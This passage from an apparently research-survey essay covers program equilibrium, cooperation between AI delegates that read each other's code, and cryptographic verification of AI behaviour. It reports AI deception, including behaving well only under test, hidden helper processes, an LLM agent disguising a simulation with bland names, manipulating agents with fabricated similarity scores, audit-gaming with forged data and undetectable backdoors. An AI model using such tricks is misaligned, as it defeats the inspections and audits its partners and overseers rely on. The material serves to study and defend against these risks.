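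Simulating just one randomly chosen opponent keeps the number of runs down but leaves a program unable to tell whom to punish. If A's program detects that B defected, B may have started it or may have been punishing C for defecting in a simulation further down.

Cooper and colleagues solve this problem by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many imaginary earlier rounds there are. Each program then simulates all the players with the first part of the sequence removed, which places them in an earlier round. Each simulation has fewer rounds left than the one that started it, so the process ends, and each program receives the full history of every player's actions. With this shared sequence, the programs can sustain any combination of average payoffs that the players could reach by coordinating their actions, as long as each player gets more than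 the security level.

Without a shared random sequence, the programs can sustain fewer outcomes. Cooper and colleagues work out which outcomes their own design can reach, and prove that no program relying on simulation alone can reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's exact-matching programs can. Their design does reach the full range in games where each player's action adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff, regardless of what the others do. In other games, delegates would need a source of random numbers that they all trust to reach the full range. A third party or a cryptographic protocol could easily supply one.

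### Whether independent designs recognise each other

These programs would be of limited use if each cooperated only with programs of its own type. Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that FairBot, PrudentBot and GroundedFairBot cooperate with one another. CIMCIC, a program from Critch and colleagues that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", also cooperates with all three. CliqueBot does not cooperate with any of these four.

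FairBot and GroundedFairBot cooperate with each other because copying makes GroundedFairBot behave like a second FairBot. If there is a proof that GroundedFairBot cooperates, FairBot finds it and cooperates, and GroundedFairBot then cooperates too, either outright or by copying. So if GroundedFairBot's cooperation is provable, it is true, and Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists. PrudentBot needs an adjustment because it requires its opponent to defect against DefectBot, and GroundedFairBot occasionally cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld relaxes this test so that an opponent passes if it defects against DefectBot with at least some set probability, which must be no higher than 1 − ε.

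Barasz and colleagues add that two FairBots can cooperate even if they use different programming languages or proof systems, as long as the proof systems share a suitable common core. These results assume unlimited proof searches, so the problem of failed searches remains open for a PrudentBot with a limited budget.

Programs written by people who have not read this literature behave less well. In *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a podcast interview, Filan (2026) recalls entering a tournament for short JavaScript programs that could read each other's code. Many entrants only checked whether the opponent's code contained text that amounted to a promise to cooperate. Oesterheld recalls that the winner of an earlier tournament contained the words that others were looking for and defected anyway. A delegate that relied on such signals would be treating words as binding, which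 Hobbes warned against.

### Cooperating with whatever is similar

Both approaches require full access to the other program. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) examines what two agents can achieve if each sees only one number, which measures how different they are. Each agent's owner chooses a threshold, and the agent cooperates if the number is at or below it.

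In their example, the number is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent. The payoffs are those of the running example, except that defecting on a cooperator brings 4. If both owners choose a threshold of 1, the number never exceeds it and both agents always cooperate. If one owner lowers the threshold to 0.9, hoping to defect a little more, the gap becomes 0.1. That owner's agent then cooperates 80% of the time and the other agent 90%, and the owner's average payoff falls from 3 to 2.9.

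The example depends on the payoffs. With a temptation of 5, the same move raises the owner's payoff to 3.08, and full cooperation breaks down. A measure that reacted more sharply to differences could restore it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove that for any outcome that gives each player at least the security level, some measure can support it. However, the measure they construct for the proof only shows whether each policy is exactly the agreed one, which is the same test CliqueBot uses, but run by whoever computes the measure.

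Similarity is better than full access for choosing among equilibria. In symmetric games where each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff, if the similarity measure meets some natural conditions, the players have only one equilibrium they cannot jointly improve on, and it gives them equal payoffs. This rules out lopsided agreements like those in the previous section. The theorem does not cover the running example, because its payoffs are not additive in this way.

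Somebody still has to measure the similarity and report it honestly. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues suggest that a mediator could do this, or that the agents could see that they come from the same code base. The mediator would have much less power than Hobbes's sovereign because it only supplies information, but the agents would depend on it for every decision.

### Costs, and delegates built on neural networks

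Searching for a proof by trying every string of symbols in order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof, so Duclaux and colleagues worked out their results mathematically instead of running the searches. Critch and colleagues point out that if both programs test the known proof of mutual cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. However, the proof depends on the details of each program, so real systems would need a smarter search or some agreement on how to write delegates. AI systems are now good at writing formal proofs, which makes the search a smaller obstacle than it was in 2014.

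A proof of cooperation may not exist for a delegate built on a large neural network. Such a delegate consists mostly of billions of numbers adjusted by training, and Cooper and colleagues warn that proving what it will do may be difficult or impossible. DupocBot defects against any program it cannot analyse, so a perfectly cooperative delegate with opaque workings would get 0 against it. Randomness is a lesser problem. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DupocBot that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, then cooperates with probability q itself. With q = 0.95 and a large budget, two copies both cooperate at least 90% of the time.

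Filan suggests, and Oesterheld agrees, that the results about proof can model agents that have good reasons, short of proof, for their beliefs about each other. Whether anything like Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs is an open question, so FairBot's guarantee may not carry over to a language model that has read another model's instructions and concluded that the other model seems cooperative.

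Simulation suits neural networks better, because a program can run a network without analyzing how it works. But simulation takes more computation. At ε = 0.05, a decision that would otherwise take one run of a large model takes about 20, and each side has to run its own chain of simulations. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post, also lists long running times as a weakness of this method. Raising ε to one third cuts the average to three runs, but a constant defector then earns about 2.33 against GroundedFairBot, which earns 0.67.

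Training networks to cooperate in this way is harder still. A network that takes another network as its input has to process something at least as large as itself, and Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues knew of no successful attempt. The single number they use instead avoids this problem. But networks that started from random settings and trained by responding to each other generally learned to defect. They reached partial cooperation only after the researchers trained them to cooperate with copies of themselves and to defect against randomly generated opponents.

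## What deception does to cooperation through code reading

FairBot and the other programs described so far cooperate because each reads the code its opponent actually runs. A delegate dealing with a stranger will usually have less information. It might be able to send the other agent test questions, or it might know only which company trained that agent. Cooperation then depends on whether a player can change what its program does without the other side noticing.

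### When a defector looks like a cooperator

Duclaux and colleagues model partial knowledge by giving each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. A belief assigns a probability to each permitted program. If B submits program p_B, A's program receives the belief τ_A(p_B) and uses it to choose an action. The function τ_A describes what A can learn about B. If τ_A always gives probability 1 to the program B submitted, A knows B's exact code, as in the earlier sections. If it gives the same belief whatever B submits, A learns nothing, and choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the base game.

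An undetectable deviation is a change in what a program does that leaves everything the other side observes about it unchanged. Formally, A has undetectable deviations if, for every program p_A that A could submit, every belief μ that A's program could receive and every action x, there is a permitted program r with

τ_B(r) = τ_B(p_A) and run(r, μ) = x.

The first condition means B cannot tell r from p_A, and the second means r takes whatever action A wants. The two conditions cannot hold together under full transparency, because B can then tell any two different programs apart, and a single program cannot both cooperate and defect on the same information.

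Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, program equilibria without randomising produce exactly the outcomes of the base game's Nash equilibria without randomising. The proof is short:

1. Take a program equilibrium in which A's program plays a and B's program plays b. Let x be A's best reply to b in the base game.
2. Some program r looks to B just like A's current program, but plays x on the information it receives about B.
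3. If A submits r, B's program receives the same belief as before and still plays b. A's payoff becomes what x earns against b.
4. A cannot gain by switching programs in an equilibrium, so a must already be as good a reply to b as x is.
5. The same argument applies to B, so a and b form a Nash equilibrium of the base game.

In the other direction, every such equilibrium of the base game remains a program equilibrium, just as it does under full transparency.

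In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only joint defection, which gives each player 1, and eliminates all the better outcomes that were possible under the folk theorems. Joint cooperation fails even under a much weaker condition than the theorem's. If just one permitted program looks like A's cooperative program but defects, A can submit it and get 5 instead of 3.

Cooperation also fails when only one side can deceive. Duclaux and colleagues show that a player who can deviate undetectably always plays a best reply in equilibrium, whether or not the other player can do the same. If only B can, B defects however open A is, because defection is the best reply to anything A does. A would then get 0 by cooperating and can get at least 1 by always defecting, so A defects too.

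### How reliable an inspection has to be

Most inspections reveal something. Suppose that B's program inspects A's program before acting, defects if it discovers that A's program will defect, and otherwise cooperates. Let q be the probability that the inspection exposes a defecting program. If A submits a cooperative program, A gets R = 3. If A submits a defecting one, A gets P = 1 when the inspection exposes it and T = 5 when it doesn't, which averages 5 − 4q. Cooperation holds if R ≥ qP + (1 − q)T, or

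q ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

This is the same expression as the minimum δ in repeated play, with the chance of exposure replacing the weight on the future. False alarms raise the minimum q. If the inspection also flags an honest program with probability f, A earns only 3 − 3f by being honest, so q must be at least 0.5 + 0.75f.

A fairly poor inspector is therefore good enough for the running example. The requirement becomes much stricter as the temptation grows, with R and P held at 3 and 1:

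| Temptation T | Required q | Defectors the inspection may miss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 in 2 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 2 in 9 |
| 100 | 0.98 | about 1 in 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | about 1 in 500 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999998 | about 1 in 500,000 |

A temptation of 1,000 might represent conquest, after which the winner no longer needs partners, like the usurper in the Foole's argument. Nine inspections that each expose half of all defectors would together reach a detection rate of 0.998 if they were independent, but inspections of the same code rarely are, and a trick that gets past one will often get past the other eight. It would also be hard to establish that an inspector is this good. Being 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1 in 500 would take about 1,500 trials without a miss, and the trials would have to include the tricks the real opponent would use.

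The victim's possible loss has a similar effect. Suppose A thinks there is a probability m that B's program is a defector in disguise, and that betrayal would leave A with −1,000 instead of 0. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 3(1 − m) − 1,000m, while openly defecting yields 1. A should cooperate only if m is below about 0.2%.

Duclaux and colleagues gave this kind of caution to the eight programs in their population simulations. Each program then cooperated only if it assigned a probability of at least α to its opponent being one it would want to cooperate with. The researchers measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes. With α = 0.8 and signals based on how programs behave, every equilibrium was joint defection at 47% transparency. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached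 it. With α = 0.5 the threshold was 14%, and with α = 1 only full transparency was enough. These figures assume one of the two answers to the open problem about proof lengths, and none of the eight programs was designed to pass for another.

A record of honesty does not make up for weak inspection when the stakes rise. Leskelä points out that most agents would prefer to be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they intend to do later. As the stakes rise, agents may also expect fewer future dealings, because one of them might be able to eliminate the others. Code reading could therefore support much routine trade between delegates and still fail in the encounter that matters most, the kind that worried Hobbes.

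### Four ways to deceive a code reader

The simplest deception is to show one program and run another. DiGiovanni and Clifton regard this as an obstacle to using program equilibrium in practice, since each agent must show that the code it shared governs its behaviour. Hardware that reports which code it is running, covered in a later section, is meant to provide that proof.

A program can also behave well only when it is being tested. Duclaux and colleagues note that if B sees only how A's program responds to a set of test inputs, A can deviate on every other input without being detected. Testing deters A only if the program cannot distinguish a test from the real interaction, and AI researchers worry about "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. Even with access to all of a neural network's internal numbers, B may not be able to tell how the network will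 behave, because it could contain a backdoor (a hidden response to a secret trigger), which the next section discusses.

An agent can also deceive by acting through an undisclosed helper. Leskelä observes that an agent could keep quiet about processes it started earlier that now run separately from it. A farmer's delegate could open its code to the neighbour and cooperate every time, while an undisclosed second program drains the neighbour's bank account. Even a complete and accurate reading of the delegate's code would not reveal the second program.

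Finally, an agent can alter its environment before the inspection. Leskelä writes that even after thoroughly inspecting an agent's internal structure, it would take considerable resources to make sure that the agent had not secretly changed something relevant beforehand. For example, a delegate could rig a warehouse scale to show zero, then promise to pay as soon as the scale registers a delivery. Its code would follow the promise exactly, but the rigged scale would keep the payment from being triggered.

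Better code reading does not prevent deception that uses a helper or a rigged scale. In both cases, the player's real action in the base game is no longer just the output of the inspected program, so the player can still deviate undetected even when that program is fully public. Leskelä thinks requiring agents to disclose everything relevant would be unworkable, because even tiny differences between two agents' beliefs could matter.

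All four methods work better for the more capable side. Leskelä expects differences in ability, or even local blind spots, to make hiding one's intentions a viable strategy. An inspector may need to be far more capable than the agent it inspects, and even that might not be enough. No human, for example, could predict a salamander's next action from a snapshot of its brain.

### Revealing secrets on condition

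Agents also have honest reasons to hide things. A buyer does not want the seller to know the highest price they would pay, but the buyer's delegate may reveal that price by publishing its code. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) study players who can make disclosure depend on what the other side has committed to.

Their main example is a dispute over territory. Country 1 proposes a division, and Country 2 accepts it or goes to war. Country 1 does not know whether Country 2's army is strong or weak. Suppose, for illustration, that the whole territory is worth 1, each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and Country 2 wins with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. War is then worth 0.7 to a strong Country 2 and 0.2 to a weak one. If Country 1 thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is strong, its best offer is 0.2. That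 gives it 0.66 on average, whereas an offer of 0.7, which even a strong rival would accept, leaves it with 0.3. A strong Country 2 rejects the low offer and the countries fight, although both would be 0.1 better off if Country 1 took 0.2 of the territory and Country 2 took 0.8.

Country 2 could invite inspectors to see its army, but they would discover its weak point, which Country 1 could then attack. Without an inspection, Country 1 has to guess which of two locations is the weak point, and the risk of a wrong guess deters it from attacking there. If Country 2 would lose more from an attack on the weak point than it would gain from a peaceful settlement, it refuses the inspection and the war goes ahead.

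Conditional disclosure solves this. Each country submits a device, such as a program, that reveals the country's secrets only to the agreed counterpart device, which offers the split and leaves the weak point alone. If either country submits anything else, the other's device reveals nothing and carries out a punishment. A player's minimum is the lowest payoff the others could hold it to while keeping their own secrets from it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any achievable payoffs that give each player at least its minimum. This includes every efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. Where players cannot prove what they disclose, an agreement also has to make lying unprofitable, and in some bargaining problems no efficient agreement does so.

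The theorem shows how players can overcome secrecy and restore efficiency, but only if disclosure is verifiable, meaning that a player can withhold information but cannot falsify it. If Country 2 could borrow tanks for the day of the inspection, Country 1 would have no reason to trust what it saw.

The devices in the proof recognise only one another, as CliqueBot does, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also built a more flexible version from GroundedFairBot. Each program simulates the others to see whether they disclose and cooperate, but with a small probability ε it discloses and cooperates unconditionally. The programs have no access to their depth in the chain of simulations, because a program that can detect that it is being simulated could cooperate there and defect in the real game. A deviator can gain at most u((1 − ε)⁻² − 1), where u is the largest payoff in the game. With ε = 0.01, this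 limit is about 2% of u, or 0.10 when u is 5 and about 20 when u is 1,000. The latter is several times the reward of 3 for cooperating, so high stakes weaken this guarantee too.

DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping private information hidden by separating it from the part of the code that contains the strategy. Alternatively, the agents could place copies of themselves in a sealed box. The copies would read each other in full and report only the resulting actions and agreed disclosures, and the box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything else. DiGiovanni and Clifton say this needs no mediator because the agents make all the decisions, but both sides would still have to trust whoever built the box.

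### Language models that exchange code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether language models can predict cooperation from the code of 239 strategies, which they disguised in two ways. For the "masked" version, they removed all comments and gave the strategies meaningless names. For the "obfuscated" version, they replaced nearly every name in the code with a random string. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was correct on 88.0% of the masked programs and 84.2% of the obfuscated ones. Models did worse on strategies that involve chance.

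An inspector that exposed 88% of defectors would sustain cooperation for temptations up to about 17. The test shows that models can do without helpful names, but its results probably overstate how well they would do against an author who set out to fool them. The disguises left each program's logic intact, and the strategies came from a public library whose contributors had no reason to mislead a reader.

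Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had models write programs to play against each other, and gave each copy of the model Kimi-K2 one of three objectives. Payoff-maximising agents tried to score as highly as possible. Cooperative agents did the same but avoided deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and deceptive agents could mislead the opponent through the logic or presentation of their code. In each of ten stages, every agent read the opponent's previous program and wrote a new one. The new programs, which could read each other's code, then played a game. The researchers ran each pairing ten times.

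The agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs of the running example, and the Coin Game, in which two players collect red and blue coins on a small grid. A player earns 1 point for collecting any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2 points.

Deceptive agents gained little from deception. They attempted exploitation most often and were the only type to use feints with any frequency, but they did not substantially outscore their opponents. All three types did best when paired with a cooperative agent. Cooperative agents lost only a moderate amount to the other two types.

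The two games differed more when Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the scores to simulate populations in which successful types spread. In the Coin Game, payoff-maximisers took over from every starting mix and eliminated both cooperative and deceptive agents. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation lasted there because strategies like tit for tat are easy to program, whereas the Coin Game requires spatial and temporal planning that is harder to program.

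One deceptive agent in the Coin Game noticed that its opponent always moved predictably, so it decided to simulate the opponent's next move and choose the best response. To hide this, it wrote a plan to copy the opponent's helper functions so that the code would look "harmless and familiar", add a decoy function, and never mention simulation. The finished program left out the decoy but used bland names such as "score_after" for the simulation. A careful reader could still have found it, because the code contains the loop that simulates the opponent.

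The experiment's main limit is that its rules guaranteed each program received the code its opponent was about to run. An agent could mislead only by writing confusing code, not by swapping programs, using a helper or tampering with the game. Both games were also small and had only two players. The finding that deception gained little therefore applies to a setting that excludes the four methods described above.

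Exchanging code already works fairly well when nobody has a reason to deceive. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had o4-mini read a partner's program and write the best response to it. The agents quickly found the best joint outcome in three simple games where both players always receive the same payoff, but they were unstable in a more complex foraging task. Lin and colleagues justify sharing code openly by noting that agents have no incentive to deceive each other in fully cooperative settings.

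### Tests with newer models

Reading has improved since those experiments. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes a 2013 tournament in which attempts to analyse opponents' code failed so badly that the top three places went to programs that ignored it and played at random. In Glass's own tournament, the strategies are short documents in plain English. A language model reads both players' documents and works out whether the first player's strategy implies sharing a sum equally or taking all of it. Claude Opus 4.6 judged all 81 pairings of nine strategies. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with it on 97.5% of them and Claude Fable 5 on 96.3%.

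In Glass's tournament, a strategy that shares with exactly those who would share with it came first, and one that always takes came last. However, the language model carries out the same text that everyone reads, so no player can promise one thing and do another. The model also settles cases that the documents leave open, such as when two players would each share only if the other would, and it had both share. It therefore acts as a third party that interprets the terms and enforces them.

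Work on larger groups has also begun. *When Transparency Backfires* (2026) studies corruption in groups of five language-model agents with a fixed leader over 15 rounds, under one disclosure policy.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma after telling them how similar their opponent was to them, as a percentage. Such a figure is much easier to fake than code. Without this information, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six of the nine always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, switching somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level.

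The researchers then told five of the models where the score supposedly came from. In some cases, they said it came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, which provide no evidence about how an opponent will act. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 treated such scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to the random scores much as they did to meaningful ones.

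A random score does not depend on the opponent's program, so no deviation can be detected and the only equilibrium is joint defection. A model that cooperates anyway can be exploited by anyone who shows it a high score. Kundu and colleagues warn that people could use fabricated scores to manipulate deployed agents, and advise against relying on unverifiable signals.

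## Proving properties of one's own behaviour

A delegate can use cryptography to prove that its program has a particular property without revealing the program. Suppose two farmers share a bank account, and one farmer's delegate pays the bills. The other farmer wants proof that the delegate will never spend more than €500 a month, but must not see the program, because it contains the first farmer's negotiating strategy.

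### From a spending limit to a proof

The farmers first need a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. If s is the amount spent so far this month, the specification is that s never exceeds 500. A program can meet it by making a payment p only if p is positive and s + p is at most 500, and then adding p to s. The proof is that the total starts at 0, each payment leaves it at 500 or less, and a refused payment leaves it unchanged. This holds even if a neural network that nobody understands chooses what to buy, as long as every payment goes through this check and nothing else can alter s.

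Strangers can rely on proofs about a program's behaviour without trusting each other. In proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in 1997, the person who will run a program publishes a safety policy, and the program's author supplies a proof that the code obeys it. Finding the proof may take great effort, but a simple program can check it. Such proofs are also possible for larger software. CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a machine-checked proof that its output behaves as the source code does. In 2009, a team led by Gerwin Klein proved that seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, meets its specification. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, took about 20 person-years, and assumed that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly.

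Proof-carrying code requires the other side to have the code. To keep the program secret, the first farmer can publish a cryptographic commitment to it, for example by putting the program's text and a long random number through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string that nobody can feasibly reverse. A commitment needs two properties:

- **Hiding** means that the string reveals nothing about the program. Without the random number, the second farmer could hash one guess after another and see which matched.
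- **Binding** means that nobody can feasibly find a different program that fits the same string, so the first farmer cannot swap programs later.

The delegate then attaches a cryptographic proof to each payment, showing that a program matching the published commitment produced the payment when run on the invoice. The proof is zero-knowledge, meaning that it reveals nothing beyond the truth of that statement. The proof system must also be sound, meaning that a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted.

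*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system for agents that shop on a user's behalf, for example by buying a laptop within a spending limit. It uses the commitment to the program as the agent's identity. The proof shows a merchant that the registered program is the one running, not just that somebody holds a signing key. This rules out one kind of undetectable deviation, showing one program and running another, without anyone having to read the code.

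The proofs restrain the first farmer only if the bank refuses payments that lack one. The bank also has to keep the running total. Otherwise, a delegate that has spent nothing could produce valid proofs for a €500 payment to each of two shops, because each proof would start from a total of zero. The bank doesn't need to understand or judge the delegate's program, but it is still a third party that both farmers depend on.

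### Turning the rule into arithmetic

Zero-knowledge proofs work on equations, so a compiler must first translate the specification into equations. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, gives a translation in which 0 stands for true and any positive number for false. The statement "x = y" becomes (x − y)², "A and B" becomes the sum of the two values, and "A or B" becomes their product. A check that a number lies in a permitted range gives 0 if it passes and 1 if it fails.

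Suppose the delegate has spent €400 and tries to pay another €150. The new total must equal 550 and be at most 500. If the delegate reports 550, the equation gives 0 but the range check gives 1, so the sum is 1. If it reports 500, the range check passes but the equation gives (500 − 550)² = 2,500. No number makes the sum 0, so no valid proof exists.

The verifier checks a long computation quickly by testing polynomials at random points. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so if d is a million and the verifier picks from about 2¹²⁴ points, a false claim passes with probability less than 1 in 10³¹.

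Small mistakes in the translation can destroy this guarantee. Fast proof systems calculate with remainders after division by a prime number, so a total that reaches the prime wraps around to zero. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses the prime 2,130,706,433 in a system for proving the output of language models. Without further checks, a delegate that had spent €400 could pay out another €2,130,706,033, and its new total would count as 0. The system must therefore prove that every number is too small to wrap around. Sable rejected the forgeries of this type that Solberg tried, but at least one would have passed if a single bound had been missing.

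In Gabbay's proposal, each action carries a certificate containing the proof and the policy's identifier. The receiving system checks this certificate much as the Airlock does in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*. Gabbay stresses that a certificate covers only the formal rule and does not show that the rule was wise or that the compiler has no bugs.

### The cost of proving a neural network's output

Proving that a payment is within a limit takes little computation. If the other side also wants proof that a particular neural network chose the payment, the proof has to cover every multiplication the network performed. The cost of doing this has fallen quickly. *zkLLM*, a 2024 system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). FlashProve,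 which appeared on 2 November 2026 in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), handles a model more than fifty times larger. Solberg gives figures for both Sable and FlashProve, where a token is a word or part of a word:

| System | Model | Proving time | Hides the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one run | Yes |
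| Sable, November 2026 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve, November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens | Yes |

Sable and FlashProve each ran on a single graphics processor. FlashProve's time is an average over batches of 24, and its model uses only about 16 billion of its parameters per token. By default, each FlashProve proof confirms only the token that follows a 1,024-token passage. An optional setting checks every token of a reply by a looser standard. Sable covers the whole reply but leaks information about the model, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal all of the model's parameters.

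A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating the same text. At public prices, a 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites an overhead of 71 to 93 times for FlashProve. Delegates could afford such a proof for the final decision in a €500 purchase, but perhaps not for every message in a long negotiation. Trusted chips can certify a computation with less overhead, but the parties then have to trust the manufacturer.

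Sable and FlashProve prove the output of a whole-number version of the model. Companies normally run models with rounded decimals, and the results vary slightly with the hardware and with how many requests a machine handles at once. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 picked the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. One changed token can alter everything after it, so a provider that wants to prove its replies has to serve the whole-number version.

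Song's system leaves the original model in place and checks random samples of its work. At the default settings, it accepts a reply even if the provider has replaced just under half of the tokens. That tolerance is reasonable for a customer who suspects the provider of using a cheaper model, but it would not protect the second farmer, since changing one token can turn a payment of €100 into €900.

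### Proving what a program will do in every case

Each payment comes with its own proof, but the second farmer might want to know before opening the account that the program can never exceed the limit. Model checking establishes whether every possible run of a system meets a specification, but the checker normally needs to see the system. Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues (2026) remove that requirement in *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking*. In their method, the specification and a certificate of correctness are public, while the program stays hidden behind a commitment.

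The certificate assigns a number to each state the program could be in. For the spending limit, it can assign 0 to every state with a total of at most €500 and infinity to all the others. The prover then shows in zero knowledge that the secret program starts in a state numbered 0 and cannot step from a state numbered 0 to one numbered infinity. For a promise that something will eventually happen, such as paying or cancelling every order, the numbers can count down the remaining attempts.

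Berrang and colleagues tested two versions with a time limit of two hours. The first makes no assumptions about the program's structure and handled about 4,000 states. That is too few for a delegate that counts in cents, because its spending total alone has 50,001 possible values. The second requires rules made of linear inequalities, as the spending rule is, and handled about two million states. The public specification can also reveal private information, since a seller who learns that the delegate never spends more than €500 learns the buyer's budget. Berrang and colleagues leave it to users to choose specifications that are safe to publish.

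Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A spending limit shows why. For any program M, one can build a delegate with a limit below €600 that runs M and then pays out €600. The delegate breaks its limit exactly when M finishes, so an algorithm that could always determine whether a delegate stays within its limit could also determine whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

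The theorem concerns arbitrary programs, but a developer can write a program whose behaviour is easy to prove, as with the payment check above. The second farmer can refuse any delegate that comes without a proof, though this will turn away some harmless ones, just as DupocBot defects against cooperative programs that it cannot analyse.

Size is the obstacle to proving how a large neural network behaves when its replies have limited length. Rice's theorem does not rule out such a proof, because the computation always finishes. But with a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, there are more than 10²⁵⁸ possible prompts of 50 tokens, and nobody has a compact argument that covers a large language model's responses to all of them. Developers therefore usually certify networks by testing them on a sample.

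### Passing the audit and failing afterwards

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a secret model did well on an auditor's test data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, July 2026) shows how little such a proof can mean. In its main example, an insurance company must prove that its model judges claims accurately, but would save money by denying as many as possible.

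If the company sees the audit cases before committing to a model, it can put them into its training data with the correct answers. It then adds cases that differ very slightly from each audit case and labels them "deny". A decision tree trained on this data gives the right answer on every audit case and denies nearly everything else. The model passes even if the auditor also demands a proof of correct training, because the company did train it correctly on the forged data. Adding more copies of the audit cases made the forged data pass standard statistical tests for tampering.

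One model certified as more than 99% accurate on the audit data scored below 30% on fresh data from the same source. Luck and colleagues also made models that looked almost perfectly fair to men and women in the audit but were almost completely unfair afterwards. They reviewed nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six have no protection against forged data, and the other three are vulnerable if the auditor uses public test data. Most of the experiments used decision trees, and those on neural networks were only preliminary.

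To prevent a company from adapting its model to the test, the company first makes a binding commitment to the model. The auditor then draws test cases at random, and the company proves how the committed model performs on them. If the auditor uses 10,000 cases and accepts a measured error rate up to two percentage points above the agreed limit, a model whose true error rate is more than four points above the limit has less than a 0.1% chance of being certified. The auditor must draw new cases for each test, since a company that has seen the old ones could prepare for them.

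Even then, the guarantee is only about the average over typical cases. A delegate that betrays its partner in 4% of encounters might be tolerable in small trades. But if the partner loses 1,000 from each betrayal, as in an earlier example, its average loss is 40 per encounter, compared with a gain of 3 from cooperating. The guarantee also doesn't protect against someone who can choose which cases the delegate faces.

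### Backdoors that testing and inspection miss

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that whoever trains a model can sometimes plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find. It gives two kinds of construction, which rely on different assumptions.

An attacker can alter any model by adding a check for a digital signature hidden in small details of the input. If the signature is valid, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. If forging signatures is infeasible, a tester who can only submit inputs cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. Someone who reads the code might notice the signature check.

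The other kind of backdoor stays hidden even from someone who inspects the whole model and its training data, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for simple types of network. In random Fourier feature models, the training algorithm chooses most of the network's weights at random and adjusts only the last layer. The attacker follows that algorithm but draws the random numbers from a specially chosen distribution. Distinguishing the resulting model from an honestly trained one would require solving continuous learning with errors, a problem cryptographers believe to be infeasible. A similar result for networks with one hidden layer assumes that sparse principal component analysis is hard. Neither theorem covers a large language model trained in the usual way.

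Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) showed how to hide backdoors in more general neural networks than earlier work had covered, even from someone who can inspect the whole network. Their method requires the developer to scramble the network with a strong form of code obfuscation before release, which honest developers might also do to protect trade secrets. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) showed that users can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. If the correct answer is a linear function f of the input x, a user can add random noise r, ask the model for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtract the second from the first to get f(x). Neither query is likely to contain the pattern that activates the backdoor, because both look random. The defence depends on the correct answers having a simple mathematical structure, which the right move in a negotiation probably lacks.

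Proofs of training could also help if the verifier supplied the random numbers, because the attack on random Fourier feature models depends on the attacker controlling those numbers. This would not be enough by itself, because Luck and colleagues' attack needs only forged data.

The farmers' spending limit holds even if the delegate's network has a backdoor, because the payment check runs outside the network. An attacker who triggers the backdoor could still make the delegate spend the full €500 on the attacker's worthless goods.

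### From a correct output to a harmless agent

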